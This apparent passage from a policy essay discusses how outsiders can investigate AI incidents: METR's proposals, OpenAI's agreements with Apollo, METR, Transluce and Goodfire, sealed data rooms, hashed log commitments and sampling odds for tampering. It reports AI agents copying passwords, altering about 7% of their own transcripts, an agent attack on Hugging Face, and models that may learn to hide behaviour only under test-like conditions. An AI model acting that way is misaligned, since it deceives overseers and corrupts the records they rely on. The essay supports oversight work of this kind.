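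In an ablation test, a developer would remove the training records suspected of causing a behaviour, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour disappeared. This would be much better evidence of a cause than reading transcripts, but retraining a large model is expensive, so investigators might have to use a smaller one.

METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A developer might agree to the narrower investigation but never to the full one, so any agreement to the narrower one should set a date for deciding whether to continue.

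In October, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposed wider assessments that would not have to wait for a public incident. They would cover alignment, control, and how much AI speeds up the developer's own research. The control assessment would examine whether agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected. The alignment assessment would analyse the developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may suppress evidence of something worse.

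Suppose a developer finds that its agents copy passwords, and trains the next version until its tests no longer detect this. The training may have removed the tendency, or it may have taught the model to avoid copying passwords only in situations that resemble the tests. Transcripts from the finished model could look the same in both cases. To find out which happened, investigators would need to run new tests on checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, METR wrote that experimenters would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

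### The terms OpenAI agreed in November

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length and limits |
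|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards | One training run, with a second assessment, on monitoring, still under negotiation |
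| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models, and about eight more weeks intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Unlike the Hugging Face investigators, METR can sample checkpoints from the training run, design its own experiments, and decide what to look for. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. Studying a single run can show how a behaviour developed there, but not whether incidents elsewhere in the company had the same cause. California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens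 AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders could check this allegation with the kind of survey METR proposed.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

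Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold material for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", Mother Jones reported. Security risks and intellectual property are the harms described above, and a company should have to say which one applies. Technical infeasibility is vaguer, because a company can usually search even a huge archive if it spends enough. If OpenAI cites it, Apollo should ask how much the search would cost and whether searching a random sample would be affordable.

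OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the July monitoring review, whose evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had cut.

Apollo faces a stricter rule about conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from a gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report. But to request confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and if the team is small, OpenAI may be able to guess who said it.

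OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

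OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, and all three criticised the arrangement. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. thezvi writes that the three were ostensibly dismissed for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

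OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The company says its procedures balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It has its own reasons to want credible outsiders, since *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such evaluations as additional evidence for claims about what its models can do and how well its safeguards work.

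AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters reporting cited by CNA. This is a good reason for confidentiality agreements and controlled devices, but a weaker one for limiting which employees evaluators may talk to, because the same agreement can cover every conversation. OpenAI has a better case against giving evaluators full access to its Slack, which probably contains legal advice and personal matters. Searching only for messages about a named incident would avoid most of that material.

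The agreements still give assessors more time and access than before. Six people working for four months is roughly 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 for the three people who spent six days on the Hugging Face attack. But as thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Anthropic has offered METR employee-level access, which comes closer to the October proposal. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. His objection applies equally to Apollo's six people at OpenAI, and it is a reason to ask narrow questions and sample well rather than try to read everything.

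An evaluator with wide access also isn't necessarily independent. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess.

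### Reading data that stays sealed

A developer can let outsiders read sensitive records in a secure room. During the monitoring review in July and August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI. Both researchers had escorts and used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises, but they could read internal code and documentation.

Investigators need somewhere to talk alone, because an escort could overhear what they suspect and the company could then prepare its answers. When the investigators leave, the company can check their notes for information both sides agreed to keep secret. Ideally, the person checking does not report to the managers under investigation.

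Approved queries let investigators learn from data they never read. The investigators write a program, the holder checks that its output will not reveal protected material, and the program runs on the complete records in a sealed system that releases only the answer. For example, a query could count the agents that used a password nobody had given them, without showing anyone the passwords or the customers' messages.

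Someone has to test whether the search works, which investigators can do by adding to the data 50 invented transcripts in which an agent clearly does what they are looking for. If the search finds 45, it probably misses at least a tenth of the real cases, because those are likely to be less obvious.

Query answers that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. If one query counts incidents among all hospital customers and another leaves out one hospital, the difference is that hospital's incident count. Statistical offices often suppress small counts for this reason. But in an incident investigation, a count of one may be the most important result, so a trusted reader should see the small counts that the program suppresses.

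### Fingerprinting the logs

A developer could edit its records before it opens the room or runs the query. A cryptographic commitment exposes later changes without revealing the records. It extends the idea of depositing a hash of one recording to a whole archive. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. It adds a long random string to each record, so that nobody can identify a short record by guessing its contents and hashing each guess.
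2. It computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each record.
3. It joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one remains.
4. It publishes the last fingerprint with the date, or gives it to every member of the investigation.

When the developer later opens a record, it also supplies the random string and the few other fingerprints needed to recompute the published one. An archive of a million records requires only 20 of these other fingerprints. If the result differs from the published fingerprint, something has changed. Web browsers already use similarly built public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

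If investigators can see only some of the records, they should choose them at random after the developer has published the fingerprint. The chance of finding at least one altered record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

where f is the share of records that someone altered and k is the number checked. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of finding an unaltered record, and the investigators miss every alteration only if this happens k times in a row. If someone altered 1% of the records and investigators check 300, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. They therefore have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

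| Share of records altered | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The number of checks needed to detect tampering is roughly three divided by the share of files altered, however large the archive is. Sampling therefore works well when tampering is widespread but can easily miss a single altered file. With about 1,300 transcripts, as in the Hugging Face investigation, a sample of 300 would include a single altered transcript only 23% of the time. If the developer lets a program recompute every fingerprint inside the sealed system, investigators will find even one change without sampling.

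The calculation also assumes that the developer opens every record in the sample. If someone altered 1% of the archive, a sample of 300 will contain three altered records on average. A developer that may decline six requests could usually withhold all the altered records. Investigators should count an unopened record as a failed check unless a trusted reader can open it.

A fingerprint of a developer's logs can expose only changes made after the developer takes it. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July and the outside investigators arrived on 29 July, so a fingerprint taken on their arrival could not have exposed changes made in the previous 16 days. Developers could instead publish a fingerprint of their logs every day, which would take little work and reveal almost nothing about the contents.

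Even daily commitments can't reveal an event that nobody logged, or show that a log entry was true when a computer wrote it. The second problem occurred when OpenAI's agents altered parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. Most of the transcripts contained no known alterations, and investigators could check them against the message board. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the IT company noze, therefore goes too far in heading a section "The transcript is not evidence". METR's more useful conclusion, in October, was that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. In practice, agents should be unable to write to their own logs.

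To look for missing or false entries, investigators need a record that neither the agents nor the developer controls. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in the attack, according to The Decoder. If a developer's transcripts showed only 15,000 of them, investigators would know that about 2,600 were missing. They could also compare the transcripts with records of processor use, because an agent that ran for six hours without leaving a transcript would still have used computing time.

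### A procedure for several countries

Suppose an AI agent run by an American developer on servers in Ireland breaks into an Australian hospital's computer systems. Each country has part of the evidence, and none can easily compel the others to share it. Their investigators could proceed in eight steps.

| Step | What the members do | Sign of failure | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve | Tell every holder on the first day to stop deleting records and to keep the model | A holder can't explain its deletion schedule, or relevant records disappear after the request | Partly: OpenAI says it kept HPIM in encrypted form |
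| 2. Commit | Collect a dated fingerprint of each holder's records | The fingerprint arrives late or leaves out a type of record on the list | **Untested** in AI incidents |
| 3. Classify | Sort the records by who would be harmed and for how long | One label, such as "security", covers nearly everything | **Untested** as a joint exercise |
| 4. Appoint trusted readers | Nominate readers, to whom the holder can object only with a reason | The holder rejects every technical expert, or chooses all the documents | Yes between states and at OpenAI, but **untested** with rival governments at an AI developer |
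| 5. Test completeness | Trace a random sample from an independent record | Many items have no match | Partly: METR's team traced messages, but from a board that OpenAI supplied |
| 6. Log redactions | Number every cut and record its reason | The same vague reason appears everywhere, or cuts cluster around unfavourable findings | Partly: METR publishes a summary of important redactions |
| 7. Send disputes to a neutral party | Let someone independent read the disputed passage and rule on it | The holder ignores a ruling, or disputes outlast the investigation | **Untested** for AI developers |
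| 8. Publish limits | State what the team could not check beside each finding it affects | The limitations would fit any report | Yes, in METR's Hugging Face report |

Preservation and commitment come first because neither requires the developer to reveal anything. Even a developer with dangerous secrets can agree to both on the first day, so refusing them is much harder to explain than refusing to open the records. The hospital and the server company should follow the same rules, since they also have reasons to hide their mistakes.

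Classification will be difficult if each government applies its own labels. European officials may object to sending patients' data abroad, while American officials may care more about hazardous biology. Members can agree on what each label permits, such as letting an approved chemist read a record or running a sealed query that returns a count. Each label should also have a review date. A record that reveals a software flaw might need review after 90 days, and one that describes a weapon might never become public.

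Access is probably easiest to arrange for readers from allied countries. OpenAI has voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, see prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of its safety monitors. American officials would be much less likely to accept a Chinese reader at OpenAI, and the Chinese government would probably object to an American reader at a Chinese developer. Both governments might accept a reader from a third country, though many of the best-qualified people have worked for the companies concerned.

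A redaction log should give readers enough detail to notice a pattern. An entry might read: "Cut 14, two lines from a transcript of 9 July. Reason: unfixed flaw in another company's software. Review on 1 March. No effect on the order of events." METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four AI companies, has only a one-sentence summary statement instead of a log, like the one in the Hugging Face report. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about what is important, whereas a log would let them see how much each company had cut and why. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify redactions only in their own safety documents. The exact length of a cut can reveal a name, so holders may round the lengths.

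The neutral party could be a retired judge and a technical expert, both from a country with no connection to the developer or the victim. Members should choose them before an incident. The pair would read the full passage, hear the holder in private, and decide whether to include it within a fixed time, perhaps ten days. If they miss the deadline, the passage stays out, with a note in the report that members disputed the cut. This protects the secret in the meantime and keeps a dispute over one paragraph from delaying the whole report.

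If a step fails, the members must decide which findings it weakens. A completeness test is weaker evidence without an early commitment, because the developer could have edited the transcripts and the comparison record to match. If the developer rejects every reader, the members may still be able to answer the narrow questions through approved queries, and they can settle some of the rest with the hospital's own logs. The final report should include the fingerprints from the first days, so that anyone who later obtains the records can check whether they match the ones the developer held at the time.
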